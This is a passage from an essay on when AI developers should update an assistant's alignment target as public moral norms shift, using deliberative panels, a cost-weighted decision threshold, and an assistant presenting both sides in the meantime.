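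Part of the answer is to apply the tests to both norms. If support for the old view collapses once people hear the other side, that view has no better claim than the new one to be the alignment target. The wait can also be fairly short, since three rounds of a panel take months. If researchers had already measured private opinion, they could recognise almost immediately when people were starting to voice views they already held.

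How long to wait should also depend on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that a shift is considered, L the harm of sticking with the old norm if it is, and F the harm of following the new one if it isn't. Following the shift does less harm when

pL > (1 − p)F.

If wrongly following a new norm would be three times as bad as wrongly waiting, a developer should be more than 75 per cent sure before following it. If wrongly waiting would be three times as bad, 25 per cent is enough. The old norm gets no automatic advantage, although developers will disagree about how bad each mistake would be for much the same reasons that the public disagrees about the norm.

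An assistant also doesn't have to enforce the old view while the developer waits. It can set out both sides and say that opinion is changing. This works well for a new question such as octopus farming, but it is less neutral for a settled one. A married couple who hear both sides of whether their marriage should be legal may reasonably conclude that the assistant thinks it is in doubt. Developers could limit this problem by setting a decision date when they start to wait and publishing the evidence that would change their position.
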